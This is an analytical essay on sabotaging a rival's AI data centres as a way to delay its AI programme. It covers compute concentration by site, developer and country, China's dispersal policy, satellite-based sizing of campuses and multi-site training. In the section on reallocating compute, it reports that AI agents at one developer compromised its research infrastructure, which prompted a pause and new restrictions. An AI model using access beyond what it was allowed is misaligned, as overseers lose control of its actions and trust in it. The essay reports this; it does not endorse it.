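# Giant AI Campuses and Dispersed Computing as Targets for Delaying a Country's AI

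## What would it mean to delay an AI programme by attacking its computers?

Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, come from a small number of developers who build and run them on very large numbers of specialised chips. AI compute is the working capacity of those chips. The data centres that hold them are now among the largest construction projects in the world. The research group Epoch AI points out in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a large site is recognisable in satellite images, which makes an AI programme of this size much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

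Suppose that a government fears where a rival's frontier AI development is leading and attacks the rival's computers. The rival would still have its researchers and their methods, and probably copies of its finished models, so it would in all likelihood rebuild. The attacker would gain time, at the risk of a war. Whether the delay is worth anything depends on how long it lasts, and that depends in part on whether the rival's compute is concentrated in a few very large campuses or spread across many linked sites.

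The best-known proposal based on this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system could dominate every other state if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to disrupt the project in either case, and a state that expected this would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, so they believe the AI powers are already in this position.

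The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence works through retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes MAIM as preemption, in which rivals disrupt the project before it succeeds. It limits MAIM's purpose to holding off destabilising development "for some years" until states can agree on something easier to verify. Critics dispute whether the threat would deter anyone, and there is a separate dispute over whether a state should want its compute to stay vulnerable. But given the stated purpose, sabotage has to be judged by how long it delays a programme. One act that caused a two-year delay might be enough, but if each act caused only a six-week delay, the saboteur would need eight or nine of them to gain a single year, against a victim on guard after the first.

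### Chips and gigawatts

Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 comes out at about 2.5 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 at about two thirds of one. The unit measures only peak speed. Nvidia's H800, for example, has the same peak speed as the H100 but gets less done in practice because it has worse memory and slower links to other chips.

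The other common unit is electrical power. One gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle, and a gigawatt campus is a single data centre site that draws about that much or more. Epoch AI estimates that the mix of Nvidia chips in service in late 2025 provided about 945 H100e per megawatt, or a little under a million per gigawatt. This conversion is approximate, partly because it depends on the mix of chips. By the same figures, a gigawatt of H100s alone would provide about 690,000 H100e, and a gigawatt of GB200s about 1.2 million. A site also needs power for cooling and other overheads, so a campus that draws one gigawatt in total holds fewer chips than these figures imply.

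A million H100e could support dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and four other leading developers had between 0.6 and 1.6 million each. These are median estimates with wide margins. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so a loss equal to half of its compute then would have been about a ninth of its compute a year later. Spending has kept rising since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

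### What the compute is for

People tend to imagine an attack on an AI programme as the destruction of one enormous training run. In pretraining, a model learns from a vast body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it learns to do such things as solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Training culminates in a final run, which produces the version a developer releases. If the developer loses the chips in the middle of that run, it loses some recent work and has to wait until it can continue elsewhere, so the product is visibly late.

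However, final runs take up a surprisingly small part of the compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went on the final runs of released models. The estimated shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The sample is small, and the estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending instead of operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably higher. Even if the figures were doubled, most research compute at all three companies would still have gone on other work.

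Much of the remainder goes on experiments, which show researchers which of their ideas for better algorithms or data work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes compute and researchers as useful only in combination, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and chips are of no use without ideas worth testing. A developer that loses experimental compute may still launch its next model on schedule, but the models after that arrive late or improve by less because ideas have to wait to be tested. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a 900-fold increase in the intellectual labour devoted to AI research. They expected that compute for experiments would still hold progress back. Five interviews about a hypothetical are weak evidence, but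 they suggest that an attacker who wanted a lasting effect would care more about the loss of experiments than about the loss of any one run.

Developers also run trained models (a process called inference) for their own purposes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists several internal uses: testing models, producing the trial answers that reinforcement learning needs, and powering the coding agents that work alongside staff. Developers also generate training data this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the work of agents in its research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday as of mid-August. At Anthropic, AI-driven research took about 12% of research compute in one week of July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Losing this compute is therefore a little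 like losing research staff, which was much less true in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving the public in 2025. Losing the computers that serve customers would hurt users and revenue immediately but have little effect on frontier development for some time. This is also the computing capacity a developer can most easily give up, since it can turn customers away and move the chips to research. But customers' payments help cover the cost of the chips, and some inference runs on services operated by cloud providers, whose machines the developer may be unable to reassign.

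An incident at OpenAI shows how easily compute can move between uses. In July 2026, after its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on one class of model, called Astra. Over the following week, the compute allotted to Astra fell by 59%, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed compute, and the total across the workloads that OpenAI analysed barely changed. A programme can therefore have its most important work interrupted and lose almost no compute. The comparison with an attack is limited because OpenAI's chips still worked, whereas destroyed chips could not be reassigned. OpenAI also measured how its compute was used rather than what the work achieved. The substitute work was presumably less valuable, or researchers would already have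 been doing it.

Still, the episode suggests that although an attacker chooses which building to damage, the developer has a lot of influence over which work loses computing power afterwards. If the attacker struck the site of a famous training run, the developer might resume the run on chips that had been serving a chatbot, leaving the chatbot's users without service.

### Three meanings of concentration

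Whether those other chips exist, and where, depends on how concentrated the compute is, and "concentrated" has at least three meanings in this debate. A training job is concentrated if all the chips that train the model are at one site. A company's compute is concentrated if most of what it uses, for all purposes, is at one site. A country's compute is concentrated if most of it is at a few sites, whoever uses it.

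An invented example shows how these can differ. One country has 4 million H100e, spread equally over ten sites. A developer there called Ash rents one whole site, 400,000 H100e, and does all its work there. A second developer, Birch, also rents 400,000 H100e, but splits them equally among four other sites and trains each of its models within one site. Another country also has 4 million H100e, but in two campuses of 2 million each. Its developer, Cedar, rents 400,000 H100e, half at each campus, and splits every training job between the two. The table shows the effect of losing one site in each case. For Birch, it assumes that the lost site was the one with the training job.

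| Developer | Training job's chips lost | Company's compute lost | Country's compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (ten-site country) | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Birch (ten-site country) | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| Cedar (two-campus country) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ash is the most fragile of the three programmes as a company, but its country keeps nine tenths of the national compute and could, in principle, find other computers for Ash to use. Cedar disperses every job, which looks like the most modern arrangement, but its country has the most to lose from a single event.

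Real programmes show the same mismatch. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus held about 470,000 of the roughly 1.2 million H100e that Anthropic used, on Epoch AI's central estimates. That is about two fifths of the company's compute, though uncertainty in the total means the share could be anywhere from just over a quarter to just over half. The same campus was a small part of the world's supply, since Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100e by then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that date, and the top five developers together for probably less than half. The rest belongs to or serves others, but in an emergency a government might be able to claim some of what is within its borders.

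### Three meanings of delay

Delay is the extra calendar time that a programme needs to reach a given capability because of an attack on its computers. It can be measured for a training run, a company or a country. For a training run, it is the extra time the run takes to finish. For a company, it is how much later the company reaches its next level of capability, whether or not the attack affected any particular run. For a country, it is how much later the national frontier, the best that any developer in the country can do, reaches a given level.

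The same loss can delay a training run, a company and a country by very different amounts. Suppose two companies in a country, Ash and Birch, are on course to reach some capability on 1 March and 1 May respectively, and then Ash loses its site. Ash rents other chips and restarts its training run after three weeks. But it now has far less compute for experiments, the restarted model falls short, and Ash reaches the capability only on 1 September. The run is delayed by three weeks and the company by six months, but the country is delayed by two months because Birch still reaches the capability on 1 May. In general, the national delay is *T′* − *T*, where *T* is the earliest date on which any developer in the country would have reached the capability without the loss, and *T′* is the earliest date on which one reaches it after the loss.

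The national figure matters most to the kind of government assumed in MAIM, because it fears what a rival state will be able to do and has little reason to care which company does it first. From here on, "delay" without qualification therefore means the setback to the national frontier. If a state gathered its chips and researchers into a single national project, which Hendrycks and colleagues discuss and advise against, there would be no separate company such as Birch, and the delay to the project would also be the delay to the country.

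The two months in the example may also be too low, because the calculation treats Birch as independent of Ash, and followers in AI are seldom independent of leaders. Denain and Wu write that followers catch up by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on the outputs of the leading models, or learning that something is possible and concentrating on it. If Birch had been counting on lessons from Ash's work in March, its date would slip too, and the country would lose more than the gap between its two best developers.

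## How concentrated is AI compute in 2026?

In late November 2026 the largest AI data centre in the world was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of such sites, estimates its capacity at about 1.475 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than Anthropic used for all purposes a year earlier. Colossus 2 still probably holds less than 4% of the world's operating AI compute. Some developers, however, have kept close to half of their own compute on one campus, or nearly all of it in one city.

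### The largest sites

In September 2024 the first Colossus site, also in Memphis, held the record with about 100,000 H100e. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites held it at various times before Colossus 2 took it in the middle of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in June that the record had doubled about every seven months since September 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The November figure fits that trend, since a 15-fold rise in a little over two years means one doubling every six or seven months.

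The largest campuses after Colossus 2 by computing capacity are one at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI (1.02 million H100e), the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic (818,000), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (770,000) and a Microsoft site near Atlanta (769,000). The Indiana campus ranks second by power, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newer ones. Only Colossus 2 and the Indiana campus have more than a gigawatt for computing equipment alone. Abilene has 824 megawatts, and probably passes a gigawatt once cooling and other overheads are included. The world therefore has two or three campuses of more than a gigawatt, up from none a year ago.

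The record for compute at a single site will probably rise more slowly for a while. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, although Colossus 2 should grow to about 1.8 million H100e early that year, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Some very large projects follow: a Google site with 2 million H100e in October 2027, a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

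Such forecasts have so far been more accurate about size than about timing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, which was nearly exact. It also forecast that Prometheus would pass one gigawatt in May 2026, but in late November the site was still at roughly 810 megawatts, including overheads. It expected Microsoft's giant Wisconsin site to be complete by September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now gives the second quarter of 2028. The dates forecast for 2027 and 2028 may well slip by some months too.

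A "site" in these figures can include several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart. They don't have to share a network or a user. For example, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. The largest data centre is therefore not necessarily the largest machine for training a single model.

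### Sizing a data centre from outside

Companies seldom publish how many chips a site has, so analysts infer most of these figures, chiefly from cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that some of the cooling equipment usually has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and permit filings, then buys a series of satellite images to follow the construction. It identifies the type of cooling, counts and measures the fans, and enters the results into a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. With a correction for heat from other sources, this gives the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware.

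The analysts then convert power into chips. If they do not know which chips a site contains, they infer the type from what its owner was buying at the time. A wrong guess could produce an error of 60%, even with a perfect measurement of the power. For example, Epoch AI allows about 2,090 watts for each Nvidia GB200, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a site with 500 megawatts of IT power would hold about 239,000 of them, or 605,000 H100e. If the site held Trainium2 chips instead, at 871 watts each, it would have 574,000 chips but only about 377,000 H100e.

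Companies sometimes disclose their chip counts, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2 in its IPO filing. Permits often state how much equipment a developer means to install, and at one Google site the cooling model's estimate almost exactly matched the capacity stated in a permit. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, which put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the analysts first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was far too much for its size.

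For sites that have held the record, Epoch AI expects its compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time, and its date to be right within three months. For Colossus 2, a factor of 1.3 gives a range of 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e, though the company's own disclosures should make this estimate better than most. The seven-month doubling time is also uncertain, because it is based on only ten data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied those points within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or one doubling every five to ten months.

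Epoch AI estimates that its database, which covered 99 sites in late November, includes 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Since the analysts looked for the biggest sites first, most of the missing compute is probably in smaller ones, especially those under 100 megawatts, though they could still have missed a large site outside the United States. The sizes of the leading sites are therefore fairly reliable, but the totals used to measure concentration are less so.

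### The world and the United States

The best totals are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of chips by then. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million H100e were operating if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The largest site at the time, the Indiana campus, had about 470,000 H100e, which was 3% of the world's operating compute assuming a one-quarter lag and 4% assuming two.

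The same calculation for the United States requires its share of the world total. The most commonly quoted figure, about 75%, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from public sources. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in that dataset, and China had 15%. But the dataset captured only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025, and it excluded by design any system with less than 1% of the leading machine's performance. Pilz and colleagues still believe that the distribution is broadly representative. That is a reasonable guess for the United States, where companies like to announce their machines, but a riskier one for countries where they do not.

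Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises work from October 2026 that used customs records to trace where chips went. By that estimate, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Customs records have gaps, mainly from smuggling, but they do not depend on anyone announcing a data centre. This estimate of the American share is within a few points of the earlier one, although the methods are quite different. A share of 72% to 75% of 16 million H100e means the United States had about 12 million in operation at the end of 2025, and its largest site held about 4% of that.

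According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the operating total would be roughly 40 million H100e in late 2026. Colossus 2 would then have roughly 3 to 4% of the world's compute and about 5% of America's. The five largest sites together would have about 12% of the world's, and all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would have 46%. These sites are widely scattered even within the United States, with 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and most of the others in states with four or fewer.

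Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But each company spreads its chips over many sites, some of them abroad, so even if very few companies own a country's compute, losing any single site might not reduce it much.

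### The developers

Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the five leading developers used at the end of 2025 let us compare how exposed each was.

SpaceXAI's compute was the most concentrated. Its two Memphis sites held around 550,000 of the roughly 615,000 H100 equivalents it used, or about nine tenths. The sites were almost equal in size, so losing either would have removed a little under half of the company's compute.

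Anthropic came next, with about two fifths of its compute at the Indiana campus. Amazon had a second large site, in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, probably also for Anthropic. If so, the two campuses held more than half of the compute Anthropic used.

OpenAI rents from several cloud companies, and its exposure was lower. Abilene had about 250,000 H100e at the time, around 14% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. The Microsoft site near Atlanta, which OpenAI shared, may have been more important. It had about 370,000 H100e. The terms of such arrangements are usually secret, but if OpenAI could use all of it, the site would have supplied 21% of OpenAI's compute.

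Google is the clearest example of dispersal. It had eleven sites in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, the smallest with 18,000 H100e and the largest, in Ohio, with about 210,000. The largest site's capacity equalled 13% of the compute used by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and the true share is probably lower because Google also runs other services and rents chips to customers. The result depends on what counts as one site. Google has another 140,000 H100e in the same part of Ohio, and *Data Centers 2026*, an industry survey by the newsletter Data Center Richness, treats Google's campuses around Columbus as one cluster and those around Omaha as another. Counted that way, the Ohio cluster equalled 22% of DeepMind's compute.

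Meta's year-end figure went out of date within weeks. Its largest operating site in December 2025 was in Texas, with about 170,000 H100e, or 17% of what its frontier laboratory used. By mid-January 2026, Prometheus had grown from 92,000 to about 410,000 H100e, two fifths of the laboratory's December total. Epoch AI's dates can be wrong by more than a few weeks, so Meta might belong near the top or the bottom of the ranking.

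The table compares these results, with ranges that reflect only the uncertainty in the totals. For the five companies, the ranges assume that the developer had the whole site, which is doubtful for Google and Meta.

| Whose compute, end of 2025 | Total (million H100e) | Largest known site | Compute there (million H100e) | Share of total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16 | Indiana campus | 0.47 | 3% | 2–4% |
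| United States | 12 | Indiana campus | 0.47 | 4% | 3–5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Memphis, both sites | 0.55 | 89% | 79–100% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Indiana campus | 0.47 | 39% | 27–56% |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | 1.00 | Texas site | 0.17 | 17% | 10–28% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Abilene | 0.25 | 14% | 11–20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Ohio site | 0.21 | 13% | 8–21% |

Anthropic has since become less reliant on a single campus. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave Anthropic and OpenAI 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If those forecasts are right, the Indiana campus now supplies about a fifth of Anthropic's power capacity, even though it has grown by three quarters in that time, and Abilene supplies only about 15% of OpenAI's, even though it has quadrupled. A developer expanding this fast has to take capacity wherever it can find it, so it becomes less dependent on any one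 campus without having planned to.

The other change is that developers have begun to share buildings. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus site and part of Colossus 2, so an event in Memphis that once would have hurt only SpaceXAI would now also hurt Anthropic. If a country's leading developers rent space on the same few campuses, damage to those campuses could set back several developers at once, even if the campuses hold a small part of the country's compute. The company table counts each developer's sites as its own, so the company figures for 2025 probably understate this risk slightly. How far the developers could fall back on compute that others are using is a separate question.

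### China

China matters here because it is the most likely rival in any contest of this kind and its government has an explicit policy of spreading out data centres. The evidence is thinner for China than for any other country.

Estimates of China's share of world compute run from 5% to 15%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what analysts count. The 15% comes from Pilz and colleagues' partial dataset. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future, uses Epoch AI's records of chip ownership to estimate about 5% in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, those records leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about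 a third of all the compute in the country.

If 660,000 H100e is a third of China's compute, China had about 2 million. That is 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide, which fits the estimate from customs records. I would not rely heavily on this agreement, because the trade data for checking it are inconsistent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Still, 2 million H100e is a sensible central estimate, and OpenAI alone used nearly that much.

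The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's June data is Alibaba's at Zhangbei, in northern China. An expansion took it from about 66,000 H100e in late December 2025 to 130,000 in early January. China's largest known site therefore held 3% of the national total before the expansion and 6 to 7% after it, much the same share as the largest site in the United States. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is also large. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it had about 81,000 H100e in November 2026 and will have about 141,000 in early 2028. The campus gets only about 40% as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2.

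China may have larger sites that nobody outside the country has identified. US Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data, treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Zhangbei and Horinger together account for perhaps a tenth of China's estimated compute. Public evidence does not show whether most of the rest is in hundreds of small facilities or a good part of it is in a few large ones.

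Under a programme called East Data, West Computing, China's government steers new data centres away from the crowded east towards the west, where land and electricity are cheaper, and connects the two by fast networks. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports that in 2023, a year after the programme began, China had 633 large data centres, 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 centres for "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for AI work. The programme's target for 2025 was a national capacity of 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second, in a number format more precise than the one behind the H100e. The target also covers ordinary computing, so it can't be converted into a figure for AI compute.

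China has also been building networks that let scattered machines work together. One opened in December 2025 and links computing centres in 40 cities, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The article repeats a claim that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, but Introl sells data centre services, and the claim needs better evidence than a vendor's blog. A network can make existing chips easier to pool, but it doesn't add any.

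China's lack of giant campuses like the American ones may owe more to a shortage of chips than to a choice to disperse its compute. A single site the size of Colossus 2 would have taken up about three quarters of the country's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so the shortage is unlikely to end soon. The western programme moves data centres to new regions but does not limit their size; according to one report, the Horinger campus will grow to as many as 50 buildings. If the chip shortage ended, China might well build campuses like the American ones.

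### Where the shares are heading

Larger campuses make AI compute more concentrated only if the largest site grows faster than the world total. According to Epoch AI, the total grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022, so it doubled about every seven months, as the largest site did. If both keep that pace, the largest site's share will stay at around 3%.

More recent estimates of the total's growth are lower. Epoch AI now finds that new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, which is consistent with the 2.6-fold growth in total capacity over the past year. If the record site kept growing 3.3-fold a year and the world total only 2.6-fold, the site's share would rise by about a quarter each year, from 3% at the end of 2025 to nearly 5% two years later. But the gap between those rates is well within the error of the first, and the expected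 lull in new record sites would lower the share. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, Colossus 2 would fall to about 2% of world compute by the autumn of 2027. Hyperion would bring the record site's share back to between 3 and 4% at the start of 2028.

The largest site's share will probably stay in the low single digits for the next year or two, but the developers' share of the total is rising faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and both have been growing faster than the industry. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Nobody expects exactly that to happen, and Epoch AI doubts that the underlying growth can last without a much larger economy to pay for it.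 But even if their share rises only part of the way, a campus of a given size will be more likely to be doing frontier work, and less of the compute elsewhere in the country will be doing other work.

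## Does training a frontier model require one giant site?

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), and many with considerably fewer. Outside estimates had usually been higher. The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic's chief architect. A run of this size needs a large data centre, but not a giant campus.

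An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format that developers often use for training. Chips run below this peak during training because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40% of it, 100,000 H100e perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second and complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. In 8-bit arithmetic, the format used to define the H100e, the chips are twice as fast and the run takes about 15 days.

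The first Colossus site already had that much compute in September 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, the 94 sites in its database outside the top five average roughly 140,000 H100e each, so dozens of sites could probably finish such a run in a month or two.

The exceptions to "most" may include the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggests that training Fable 5, a top Claude model released in June, took 3 × 10^26 operations. He expects about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. He also suspects that one of the cheaper models was trained partly using a bigger one, in which case its total would leave out the bigger model's run. These are an outsider's guesses. The largest known run in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*,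 which also imagines a run 100 times larger. The table shows how long each run would take in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed.

| Run | Operations | On 100,000 H100e | On 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 29 days | under 3 days |
| Fable 5 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 88 days | 9 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 146 days | 15 days |
| Anthropic's run planned for January 2027 (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 439 days | 44 days |
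| Epoch AI's imagined run | 5 × 10^28 | 40 years | 4 years |

The figures in the last column are optimistic, since a million chips rarely work together as efficiently as a hundred thousand. Still, 440,000 H100e could finish a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations in about 100 days, and each of the world's five largest campuses has more than that many. Only the hypothetical run is clearly too big for any existing site.

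Single training runs may not need to grow much either, because better algorithms have been producing gains that once came from larger runs. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could have completed about 150 runs of 10^26 operations in a year, far more than the number of models the company released. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says experiments are essential before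 a long pretraining run. These experiments are separate jobs, most of them much smaller than the final run, so a developer can run them at different sites without any special network, which is easier than spreading a single job across sites.

### Splitting a batch between sites

A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the largest models have trillions of them. In pretraining, the model processes text in large batches, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each batch, the training software computes the gradient, a list of which way and how strongly to move each parameter to reduce the model's errors. It then adjusts all the parameters and starts the next batch.

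Data parallelism divides this work among sites that each hold a complete copy of the model. Each site takes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing capacity and calculates a local gradient from that share. The sites then exchange their gradients, average them weighted by batch share, and apply the same adjustment to every copy, so the copies stay identical. For example, if one site has 60% of the batch and gets a gradient of 0.5 for some parameter, while another has 40% and gets 1.0, both use 0.7. Within each site, engineers can still divide the model among many chips, which requires much more communication.

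The time needed for the exchange between sites, or synchronisation, depends on latency and bandwidth. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between sites, which depends mainly on distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometre adds about five millionths of a second. Bandwidth is the amount of data the connection carries per second. A large model needs a lot of bandwidth because the gradient has one entry for every parameter. The time for one synchronisation is the latency plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth.

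With bigger batches, sites spend a smaller share of their time exchanging gradients, because each batch takes longer to process but the gradient stays the same size. More text also gives a more accurate estimate of the best direction for each training step, much as a larger sample makes an opinion poll more accurate, but once the estimate is good, extra text adds little. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the developer spends more compute on each step and hardly reduces the number of steps. The critical batch size therefore determines how often the sites have to exchange gradients, and so how good the network must be.

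### A ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would sit beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, equal to roughly 9 million H100e or six times Colossus 2. Running at 30% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. Colossus 2 alone would need nearly two years on the same assumptions.

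The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from other researchers' experiments, which found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. At that batch size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days allows at most 4.8 seconds per step. Epoch AI set a limit of 250 milliseconds for each synchronisation, about 5% of the computing time.

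Latency uses little of that allowance. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km, and the equipment at each site adds 28 millionths of a second. Moving the data takes most of the time. Epoch AI arranges the sites in a ring, and each site passes partial sums to its neighbours until every site has the complete gradient. At 16 bits per parameter, each link has to carry about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million billion bits) at every step. A connection of 6 petabits a second does this in 190 milliseconds, which brings synchronisation to about 220 milliseconds with latency included. Even if the chips did nothing during synchronisation, the run would last at most five days longer than at a single site.

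Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large undersea cable across the Atlantic. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second could support only a tiny model of about 560 million parameters, and each exchange would take a full second. The private network would still cost only about $410 million, with $290 million for burying the fibre, including materials, and $120 million for the switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

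The batch size is the least well-supported number in the design. Epoch AI's comparison is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens, so 1.1 billion is a long extrapolation. If the true limit were half as large, each step would take 2.4 seconds and the same synchronisation would add 9% to the training time instead of 5%. Doubling the bandwidth would bring this back to 5%, for about another $150 million. The project could therefore afford a twofold error in the batch size, but a tenfold error would be a serious problem.

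Epoch AI meant the design as a stress test, and models closer in size to known ones are far easier to train across several sites. The largest model whose training details the analysts knew was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. Under the same rules, a 100-day run for such a model would have nearly 40 seconds between synchronisations. Staying within the 5% limit would require about 17 terabits a second, less than a tenth of MAREA's capacity.

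### Why companies still build campuses

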